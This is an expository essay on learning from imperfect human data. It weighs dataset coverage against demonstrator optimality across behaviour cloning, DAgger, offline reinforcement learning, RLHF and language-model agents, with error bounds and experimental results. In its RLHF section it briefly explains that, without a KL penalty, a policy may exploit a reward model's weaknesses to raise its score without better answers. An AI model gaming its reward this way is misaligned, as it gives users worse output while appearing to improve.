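# State coverage versus demonstrator optimality when learning from imperfect human feedback

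## What the question asks, and the argument for coverage

Many AI systems learn their behaviour from people, either by copying records of people doing a task or by training on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. People make mistakes, and a developer with a fixed budget can respond by finding more skilful people or by gathering records from more of the situations the finished system will face, even if the people in those records do less well. A demonstrator is the person or system whose recorded actions the learner trains on, and its *optimality* is how close it comes to the best achievable result. *Coverage* is how well a dataset represents the situations and actions that a given way of behaving would lead to.

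Suppose a car can learn to steer from one of two logs of human driving. The first comes from an expert who never leaves the middle of the lane. The second comes from average drivers, who occasionally wander towards the kerb and steer back, sometimes late. The expert drives better, but the learner will steer imperfectly and eventually end up near the kerb, where the expert's log contains no examples. Which log would make the car safer?

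The problem is about as old as neural-network driving. Around 1990 Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, described ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted van by imitating a human driver. Because the driver kept to the middle of the road, the training data had no examples of recovering from an error, which the network would need to do when driving alone. Pomerleau used software rather than worse drivers to supply the missing examples. The software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to sit up to 1.25 metres to one side or to point up to 6 degrees off course, and adjusted the steering direction to match.

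Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, collected recoveries directly from the driver. For part of their data, they added noise to the steering so that the car drifted, then trained on the driver's corrections and left out the noise. So an expert's log can contain recoveries if researchers make the car drift while the expert drives. Coverage and optimality are separate properties of a dataset, and recording average drivers is only one way to gain coverage by giving up some optimality.

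### States, actions and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn reward over time. A *state* is the situation at one moment (the car's position, heading and speed, say), an *action* is what the driver does in it, and a *reward* is a number that scores the result. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule giving the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Following Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, the expected total reward of a policy is

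$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (With $\gamma = 1$ this is the plain sum.) If $J^*$ is the highest value any policy can reach, the gap $J^* - J(\pi)$ tells how far a demonstrator following $\pi$ falls short of optimal.

Arguments about coverage depend largely on a policy's *occupancy*, which is the share of time it spends in each state, or taking each action in each state. For illustration, suppose the expert's log and the average drivers' log each have 10,000 frames. Every frame in the expert's log shows a centred car and the right action, so the expert's occupancy of the near-kerb state is zero. The average drivers spend 3% of their time near the kerb, or 300 frames. In 200 of those frames the driver steers back, and in the other 100 the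 driver hasn't yet noticed the drift. In the remaining 9,700 frames, the average drivers take the right action 95% of the time.

Behavioural cloning, which is imitation by supervised learning, trains a learner on each log to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. The clone of the average drivers makes the right move near the kerb two times in three, and the wrong move in mid-lane one time in twenty. The clone of the expert makes no mistakes in mid-lane, but its behaviour near the kerb depends on how the network extrapolates. Neither clone is obviously better. A method that also used rewards could do better with the average drivers' log, because that log contains the right action for both places and evidence that it worked. Offline reinforcement learning takes this approach, learning a policy from a fixed dataset of actions and rewards with no new interaction.

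### Demonstrations and comparisons

Human data come in two main kinds. A demonstration records states and the actions somebody took in them. A pairwise comparison records two outputs for the same input and which one a person preferred. Researchers usually collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

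To learn from such choices one needs a model of how people make them, and the standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

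If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can show that one answer is better than another but not whether either is good. The formula also treats labellers' mistakes as random, and more likely when the two answers are close. It has no term for a mistake that every labeller makes, so if they all give an extra point for length, the fitted score includes that point.

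Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both kinds of data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. The model learns to reproduce demonstrations of good responses to about 13,000 prompts. Next, a reward model is trained on human comparisons to score outputs. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. Training adjusts the scores to maximise the probability of the labellers' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula.

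The last step is reinforcement learning against the reward model, for which Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. In its common form the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward model is only roughly right. As Liu and colleagues explain, without a penalty the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses and raise its score without giving better answers.

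Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter route that fine-tunes the language model directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) credits the method to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). RLHF no longer dominates post-training as it did in 2022. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it within one of three parts of today's post-training. The other two are instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

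A person who gives a demonstration determines both which states the data contain and how good the recorded actions are. In a comparison, the person or model that wrote the responses determines the coverage, and the labeller only judges them. Most of the responses that Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers came from their own supervised models, so hiring more careful labellers would have made the judgements more accurate without adding any new responses to the data.

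### Three things a language model's data can cover

A language model is also a policy. *From r to Q* (2024) describes it at the token level, where the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is the old text with that token added. RLHF often uses a coarser, response-level description. *CPGD* (2025) describes a version in which the state is the prompt alone, the action is the whole response, and the episode then ends. "Coverage" means different things at the two levels, and at least three meanings are worth distinguishing.

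The first kind of coverage is coverage of prompts, since every response starts from the user's prompt. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, and found that on their customers' prompts the resulting models did slightly worse than a model trained only on their own demonstrations. They attributed this partly to the mix of prompts. Public collections lean towards tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The collections also differ from the demonstrations in their answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt coverage.

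Response coverage is the extent to which the data or the model contains good answers to a given prompt. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it by the number of tries a model needs, on average, to produce an optimal response, averaged over prompts. A lower number means better coverage. If a model succeeds one time in two on half the prompts and one time in a hundred on the other half, the figure is (2 + 100)/2 = 51, and the hard prompts account for almost all of it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that next-token prediction is unlikely to give a model good coverage of a task unless the pre-training data already had reasonable coverage of it.

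Some states are partial answers that already contain a mistake. Suppose a solution to an algebra problem has a sign error in its third line. The prompt plus those three lines is a state, and in it the model should notice the error and go back. It is like the car near the kerb. Polished answers rarely contain a wrong line followed by its correction, so a dataset of a million different prompts, each with one flawless solution, would cover prompts broadly, responses narrowly and states like this not at all. This gap is easy to miss when we look only at whole responses, because we don't see the intermediate states.

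### Four ways to be imperfect

The gap $J^* - J(\pi)$ is a single number, and people can fall short by the same amount for quite different reasons.

Random slips are the mildest demonstrator errors. With many records of the same state, the slips vary and the right action is the most common one. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau dealt with drivers who occasionally steered the wrong way for a moment. His program kept 200 recent images for training and discarded mainly those the network already handled well. That rule alone would have filled the store with the driver's slips, because the network could not learn them and they always seemed difficult, so he had the program also discard some images at random.

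Errors from low skill don't average out as easily. A nervous driver may do fine on a straight road but poorly at every roundabout. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) models each demonstrator's expertise as varying with the state, and tries to recover the optimal policy from people of mixed ability. This is difficult because the same record can fit a clumsy attempt at one policy or a competent attempt at another.

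More data does not correct a consistent bias, because everybody errs in the same direction. If all the drivers in a log take bends too fast, data from ten times as many such drivers will only make the learner more certain of the wrong speed. Lambert names length bias among the unexpected challenges of RLHF. If labellers favour longer answers regardless of content, more comparisons will strengthen that bias.

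Finally, the person giving feedback or the learner may lack relevant information. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers did not write the users' prompts and could misjudge what a user had intended. Learners can have the same problem. A driver may turn left at a junction because home is that way, and, as Codevilla and colleagues note, the camera image doesn't show that. In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) found that differences between what human drivers perceive and what a car's sensors register can keep a learner from driving safely and effectively. Each recorded action may have been sensible for the driver who took it, so a more skilful driver wouldn't remove the problem, which comes from the mismatch between the information available to the driver and to the learner.

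### The argument in four premises

Offline reinforcement learning researchers have put the question outright. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) asks "which is more important, high coverage or high optimality?" and advises practitioners to put coverage first, particularly around the states that the optimal policy would probably visit. The qualification is important, since nobody needs a thorough record of driving in ditches. Spelled out, the case for coverage has four premises:

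1. A trained policy reaches states that an optimal demonstrator never shows.
2. Imperfect demonstrators record those states, and also good actions in them.
3. The learner can tell the good recorded actions from the bad.
4. The learner is not misled where the record is thin.

If all four premises hold, a learner can get a more reliable policy from broad, flawed data than from narrow, flawless data. Without (1), there is no gap to fill, so the expert's log is better. Without (3), broad data mostly add bad examples.

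Premise (1) is a claim about *distribution shift*, the difference between the states in the training data and those the trained policy meets. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that a driving model learns how experts respond to traffic situations that the experts themselves created. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance software, started a simulated car slightly out of position and checked whether it settled into a good place in the lane. A policy cloned from recorded human driving passed 5 of 24 tests. Two policies trained on-policy, meaning on data sampled from the current version of the policy being trained, passed all 24. Yet the clone had predicted held-out human driving more accurately than either of them (an average error of 0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394). The on-policy training also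 took its correct actions from human driving, so the result supports reaching the right states but has little bearing on whether worse drivers are a good way to reach them.

Clones do not always fail this way. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a cloned policy that left the lane or the road, steered back and resumed its route. This observation is qualitative, and the paper proposes a test to measure the recovery rate. The demonstrations did include recoveries from small displacements, of about a quarter of a metre and three degrees. Still, a network can sometimes extrapolate from small corrections to large ones, and how often it does so affects how much premise (1) matters in practice.

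In support of premise (2), Hoang and Mai (2024) observe in *SPRINQL* that expert demonstrations typically cover only a small fraction of the possible states and actions, and that a larger set of suboptimal ones is often easier to gather. But more data from weaker demonstrators may not be useful. If every average driver who nears the kerb goes on to hit it, the log covers that state but lacks the one action worth learning. Theorists therefore define coverage over actions as well as states. The simplest form of the coverage condition in Jiang and Xie requires that the people who produced the data had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. The concentrability coefficient measures the degree of coverage, not just whether this condition holds. Another worry is that a network's errors may not resemble human ones. Average drivers drift because they are tired or looking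 at a phone, while a network may drift because of a shadow on the road.

Premise (3) requires information that plain imitation lacks. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) proves that offline reinforcement learning on suboptimal data can outperform cloning on an equal amount of expert data, given a suitable coverage condition. But that learner receives rewards, which people's records seldom include. Without them, a learner needs a substitute, such as comparisons or knowledge of which demonstrators are experts. Hoang and Mai use the latter to give expert records more weight. A consistently biased labeller directly undermines the premise by marking bad actions as good.

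A single frame can illustrate the problem behind premise (4). Suppose a driver once cut across a verge and gained ten seconds. An estimate based on that frame makes verge-cutting look like the best action in the log, so a learner that picks the highest estimate will adopt it. A learner that can experiment would soon find out whether it really is the best. Steier (2025) explains in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an online learner creates its own coverage by exploring, while an offline learner is limited to the coverage in its data and needs *pessimism* to guard against the gaps. Pessimism lowers value estimates where data are scarce, which steers the learner away from poorly recorded actions. The KL penalty in RLHF has a related effect because it keeps the model near its reference policy. Both methods reduce reliance on thin evidence, but both can also make the learner miss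 a good action that only a few people recorded.

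## What flawless demonstrations leave out

The case for coverage begins with the claim that a trained policy reaches states that an optimal demonstrator never shows. How much harm this does depends on what the policy does in those states, whether it returns to the demonstrated ones, and how its mistakes add up over an episode.

### How small errors compound

Suppose an episode has $H$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. In states the expert visits, a clone's action differs from the expert's a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. If mistakes did not affect later states, the clone's total loss per episode would exceed the expert's by at most $H\varepsilon$. But a mistake can take the clone to a state missing from the expert's log, where $\varepsilon$ doesn't measure its error rate and it may be wrong at every step.

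Since $\varepsilon$ is an average over the episode, the worst case has all the errors at the first step, where the clone then goes wrong with probability $H\varepsilon$. If it never recovers, it pays the full cost of 1 at each of the $H$ steps. The expected loss is $H\varepsilon$ times $H$, which gives the bound

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le H^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ the learned policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from this bound, which two of them had proved the year before, and point out that some problems do reach it. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the clone has a 10% chance of going wrong at the start and losing all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 10. Spreading the errors evenly over the episode only halves this, to about 5, because the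 average mistake then comes half-way through. Either way, doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the loss.

Errors can compound even when none of them causes a disaster. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which each output depends on the one before. By their formula, a predictor that errs once in 1,000 times when given the correct previous output will average 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps when it has to use its own previous output instead. It would average 0.1 if errors did not compound.

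Now suppose that $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches. To bound the loss, imagine letting the learner act for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. At $t = 0$ the expert does everything, and at $t = H$ the learner does. Raising $t$ by one replaces a single expert action with a learner action, in a state the learner really reached. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Each replacement then costs at most $u$ times the chance of a wrong action, and adding up all $H$ replacements gives

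$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le uH\varepsilon$$

With $u = 2$ and the same values as before, the loss is at most 0.2, against 10 for the clone.

The comparison slightly favours the second method because the two error rates measure different things. An error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states is an ordinary test score. To get 0.001 on its own states, the learner must also act well in states it reached by mistake, which usually takes training data from those states. The bound's advantage also depends on mistakes being easy to correct. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back in a step or two, so $u$ is small. On a cliff road, a single slip may ruin the rest of the episode, in which case $u$ is close to $H$ and the bound is no better than the clone's.

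### Expert labels on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues turned this analysis into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the log.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

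In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never see. If the expert's share shrinks quickly enough, at least one of the policies meets the $uH\varepsilon$ bound, to within an additive constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$. The term $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best available policy on all the states collected so far. If no policy of the chosen kind can match the expert on those states, DAgger keeps that error from compounding but cannot remove it.

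The original experiments used video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human steered around a track that floats in space, and a simple linear controller learned to imitate the steering from the screen image. The controller kept falling off the track, and training it on more human laps didn't help because the laps were so similar. When trained with DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled frames per round, the controller almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

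In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its records never showed Mario standing right up against one. The policy cloned from those records often got stuck in that position, and again more expert data didn't help. DAgger's policies reached the same position in their own runs, and they learned to escape because the planner labeled it with the correct action. They covered about 2,980 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300. The distance rose to 3,030 when the planner made some of the moves in early rounds, probably because Mario then spent less time stuck in one place and the data were more varied.

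The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where only the previous letter feeds into the next prediction. Accuracy per character was 83.6% with cloning and 85.5% with DAgger. Compounding errors matter less when a mistake changes little of the policy's next input.

In DAgger, the expert labels the states the learner visits. For the car, this would add frames near the kerb to the expert's log, each labelled with the expert's correction, so the developer would gain coverage without accepting worse labels.

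DAgger has other drawbacks, though. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, note that a human labeller has to give quick steering commands that have no effect on what the car does, which is hard to do well. DAgger also requires letting a half-trained policy drive. In simulated tests by Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, the policies that DAgger ran while collecting data on a humanoid robot earned 80% less reward than the expert, which on a real robot could mean a lot of falls.

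### When an expert's log is enough

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach.

In the easy regime, the learner's policy class is broad enough that some setting of its parameters reproduces the expert exactly. With enough expert data, the error rate goes to zero, leaving no errors to compound.

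In the hard regime, the learner can't match the expert, perhaps because it sees less or has a simpler model, and it reaches states the expert never visits. Some error will remain however much data the expert provides, and the log contains no examples of how to recover. They conclude that a learner in this regime needs repeated access to the expert.

Between these lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. The learner still can't match the expert, but the expert visits every state that the learner does, at least occasionally. Let $C$ be the largest ratio of the learner's time in a state to the expert's. Cloning then loses at most

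$$\min(HCu\varepsilon,\; H^2\varepsilon)$$

In the running example, $C = 5$ gives a loss of at most 1. At $C = 50$ the bound is back to 10, so an expert who rarely visits the important states is hardly more useful than one who never does. Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE for this regime. It uses a simulator to find which states the learner visits, then adjusts the training on the existing demonstrations to match. Under varying assumptions, this removes the factor $C$ without querying the expert again.

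In human driving, the previous action nearly always predicts the next one, since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. A cloned policy that relies on this pattern scores well on held-out data. But once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking because it was already braking, and the car stays stopped. The human driving log has few examples of someone braking for no reason and then releasing the brake.

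Spencer and colleagues found that the standard simulated benchmarks for imitation learning were in the easy regime, and that plain cloning solved them when the model was large enough. They speculate that many real applications belong to the Goldilocks regime. Imitating a human driver from a car's camera plainly doesn't meet the easy regime's condition, because of the differences in perception that Grislain and colleagues described.

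### What a poor policy's data can add

If the expert isn't available for questions and there is no simulator, a developer may still have plenty of records from weaker performers. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, showed how to use them. Their method, MILO, takes a small set of expert state-action pairs and a large set of transitions from a worse policy, each recording a state, an action and the state that came next. It doesn't treat the worse policy's actions as examples to copy. It uses them to learn how the world responds to actions, in three steps:

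1. Train several neural networks on the weaker policy's transitions to predict the next state.
2. Add a penalty wherever the networks disagree, which tends to happen where data are scarce. This is pessimism, applied to a model of the world.
3. Inside the learned model, search for a policy whose states and actions resemble the expert's and which stays out of the penalized regions.

The learner can now practise recovering inside the model. If it drifts from the expert's path, the model predicts where it will end up, and the search favours actions that bring it back.

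The guarantee for MILO has two error terms. One comes from having few expert samples and grows linearly with $H$ rather than quadratically. The other comes from errors in the world model. In problems with finitely many states and actions, it shrinks as $\sqrt{C_E/n}$ once the data are plentiful, where $n$ is the number of offline transitions and $C_E$ is the largest ratio of the expert's occupancy to the offline data's frequency. So if the weaker policy visits the expert's least-covered state-action pair a quarter as often, the developer needs four times as much data to keep this term the same size. The bound doesn't depend on that policy's overall performance, so even a terrible policy is good enough if it sometimes takes the expert's actions in the states the expert visits.

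Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots. For each robot, they used a million transitions from policies that scored between 25% and 66% of the expert's reward. They repeated the test with data from policies about half as good, and from random behaviour. The scores below are fractions of the expert's reward.

| Simulated robot | Weaker policy's score | MILO with its data | With data from a policy about half as good | With random data |
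|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 0.40 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

MILO performed much better than the policies that supplied most of its data, and it beat cloning on all five robots. Cloning the combined expert and weaker data worked better than cloning the expert data alone, but it still did not match the expert because cloning imitates good and bad examples alike.

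The right-hand columns are harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues attribute the decline to falling coverage, but they used the weaker policy's reward as a stand-in for coverage instead of measuring it. Coverage and optimality therefore change together in the experiment, so we can't tell which caused the decline. The researchers also deliberately kept the expert samples sparse, because cloning works on these robots with even one complete expert run. MILO's advantage therefore appears in a setting designed to be difficult for cloning.

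### Does a longer horizon really hurt cloning?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) is the most serious challenge to premise (1). It shows that cloning can avoid the horizon penalty altogether if it uses log loss, which trains the policy to give high probability to the expert's recorded actions, as language model training already does.

Their argument is based on whole episodes instead of single steps. Let $p$ be the chance that the learner and a deterministic expert disagree at least once in an episode. They take the same actions until they first disagree, so they pass through the same states until then. This makes $p$ the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, so data from the expert are enough to estimate it, with no correction for distribution shift. If the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and $R$, disagreeing can reduce it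 by at most $R$, so the expected loss is at most $Rp$.

This doesn't contradict the older bound. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step can make $p$ as large as $H\varepsilon$, and if each step is worth up to 1 then $R = H$, which gives $H^2\varepsilon$ again. The new part is how quickly $p$ falls with more data. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's, and trains on $n$ expert episodes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, log-loss cloning achieves

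$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon enters the bound only through $R$. In the running example, $p$ was 0.1 and the loss was 10 out of 100. If the horizon grows to 1,000 steps and the set of policies stays the same, the loss can rise a hundredfold under the older analysis, to the maximum of 1,000. Under the new analysis, $p$ can stay at 0.1, so the loss is at most 100 out of 1,000, the same share as before.

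Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the expert for labels can't improve on this in general. For some problems with only two states and two actions, every method has an expected loss of at least a constant times $H/n$, even when recovering from a slip adds at most 1 to the loss.

The result has conditions, and they decide how far it applies to human demonstrators:

- **The learner can represent the expert.** When it can't, the leftover error may again grow with the horizon, depending on how one measures the mismatch.
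- **The learner uses the same parameters at every step**, as a transformer does. A learner with a separate rule for each step has more to learn as the horizon grows. The penalty then returns, and DAgger can reduce it.
- **The expert is deterministic.** If the expert's actions vary at random, the loss can fall as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with rewards at every step the learner may need a number of episodes proportional to $H^2$. Only variation that affects the outcome counts here, so a driver who switches harmlessly between two equally good lines causes no trouble.

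Human demonstrators don't meet the determinism condition, and often don't meet the representation condition either. The experiments met the representation condition by design, because the expert was a neural network and the imitator had the same architecture. With rewards rescaled to a fixed range, the loss didn't grow with the horizon for a simulated walking robot or for the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex expert.

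This theorem mostly concerns what Spencer and colleagues call the easy regime, but it does narrow premise (1). A learner that strays into unfamiliar states isn't necessarily in trouble, and if more expert data would stop it straying, a developer may do better to collect more of it. Interaction can still help, as Foster and colleagues show with a two-step example in which the expert's first move follows a complicated rule but a wrong first move is easy to correct. A learner with only logged demonstrations has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger only has to learn the correction.

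### Steering angles are not multiple choice

The argument about disagreements works when the learner can match the expert's action exactly, as it can when choosing among a few buttons or words. A steering angle is a real number, and a learner will almost never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner sees $n$ exact samples of a well-behaved curve and can predict the curve to within about $1/n$ on average, yet never predicts a value exactly. Such a learner disagrees with the expert in every episode, so $p = 1$ and the episode-counting bound is useless. How well the learner performs depends instead on whether the small differences grow.

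Imitation errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, $H$. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of a push fades quickly both under the expert's control and with no control at all. Any learner restricted to smooth policies without memory (with, at most, random noise that doesn't depend on the state) can still have an error when deployed that is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130. If the system is unstable without control, the factor is $2^H$, or about 1,000 after ten steps, and this limit applies to every algorithm that learns only from expert trajectories.

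The proof depends on missing coverage. It considers two possible worlds that respond differently to a sideways push. The expert handles both, but near the target its demonstrations never involve a sideways push, so the logs from the two worlds look identical. The learner must still do something when it drifts sideways, and any smooth response that agrees with the log will amplify the drift in at least one of the worlds. Knowing the reward doesn't help, so offline reinforcement learning on the expert's log has the same problem.

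These are worst-case results. The walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and its imitator showed no horizon penalty. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies, which can represent complicated distributions over actions, did better than ordinary cloning on one of their hard systems. They also proved that ordinary cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out and the expert can recover from disturbances.

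Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that robotics researchers already use. With *action chunking*, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. In a system that settles down by itself, this gives small errors time to fade before the policy can react to them and make them worse. Action chunking needs no change to the data.

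Systems that don't settle down by themselves need different data, which can be collected by adding noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, as Codevilla and colleagues did for driving. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps errors from growing exponentially, without further queries to the expert, as long as the expert can recover from the disturbances. On a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods such as DAgger. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies sometimes produced poor data.

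The technique goes back to Laskey and colleagues, whose DART algorithm adjusts the noise to imitate the errors of the trained robot. When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than plain cloning. On the simulated humanoid, adding noise to widen coverage lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection.

The work on continuous control also shows a weakness in the usual definition of coverage. If the goal is to match the expert, the expert's own log has perfect coverage by that definition, because the ratio of the expert's occupancy to the data's frequency is 1 everywhere. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a learner trained on that log can still fail badly. For a robot or a car, the data must also include the states just beside the expert's path.

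### Correcting language-model agents

A language model working as a software agent may take dozens of turns to fix a bug, during which it searches, reads and edits files and runs tests. Its state includes all the earlier text, so an early search in the wrong file remains part of that state for the rest of the task.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far multi-turn language model agents drift from the expert they imitate. They converted the history at each turn into a numerical vector and compared the agents' vectors with the expert's. The gap dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30 and then rose more slowly. The agents had already trained on thousands of the expert's runs, so training on them had not removed the gap.

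In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to agents of this kind. The students were small models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was chosen at random to act, with the student chosen more often as training went on. The teacher supplied the action to learn from at every turn, including those when the student acted. They tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with automatic checks, and 466 of the issues ran in their setup.

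| Training method | 4B student, issues solved | 8B student, issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

For the 4B student, the advantage over cloning is about 20 issues, so chance could account for some of it, but the 8B student shows the same ordering. A separate measurement supports the distribution-shift explanation. On states that the 4B student reached by itself, cloning at first reduced the divergence between its choices and the teacher's from about 0.27 to 0.10. Further cloning on flawless demonstrations then made the student a worse imitator on those states, raising the divergence to 0.126. With mixed control, it stayed near 0.10.

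On-policy distillation also has the teacher supervise states that the student reached, but the student takes every action. It barely beat cloning at the smaller size. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak students getting lost early, so that most of the teacher's advice concerns hopeless situations. The two methods also use different training objectives, so the comparison is confounded, but the result fits the advice to first cover the states that a good policy would visit and those just off its path.

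Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler scheme. The student starts the task, the expert takes over at a random turn and finishes it, and training uses only the expert's part of runs that pass the tests. This loses DAgger's guarantee but lets researchers check whether each correction led to a working solution. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 39.0% of issues after training on 961 corrected runs plus 961 ordinary expert runs, against 36.0% with 3,000 expert runs alone. Adding another thousand or so expert runs to the mixed set raised this to 40.0%.

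They also tried training on the student's own turns in the corrected runs. The states were unchanged and every run still ended in success, but some of the labels now came from the student. The score dropped from 40.0% to 31.8%, barely above the student's 31.2% before any of this training, so reaching the right states helped this student very little without the expert's actions in them. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter student showed no such drop.

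## Measuring coverage, and learning cautiously from uneven data

The experiments with student agents suggest that a useful measure of coverage has to count actions as well as states. It also has to specify whose behaviour the data should cover, because no dataset covers everything.

### Covering one policy or every policy

The standard measure is the *concentrability coefficient*. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be policy $\pi$'s occupancy of a state-action pair, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be that pair's share of the dataset. Then

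$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 2% of the data, the ratio for that pair is 5, and $C^\pi$ is the largest such ratio. $C^\pi$ can't be less than 1, because both sets of shares add up to 100%. If the policy uses a pair that the data lack, $C^\pi$ is infinite. Steier notes that in that case, without further assumptions, no method can consistently improve on the people who produced the data.

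$C^*$ is the coefficient of the optimal policy, and $C_{\text{all}}$ is the maximum coefficient over all policies. Data with a small $C^*$ cover the optimal policy (single-policy coverage), while data with a small $C_{\text{all}}$ cover every policy, including bad ones (global coverage).

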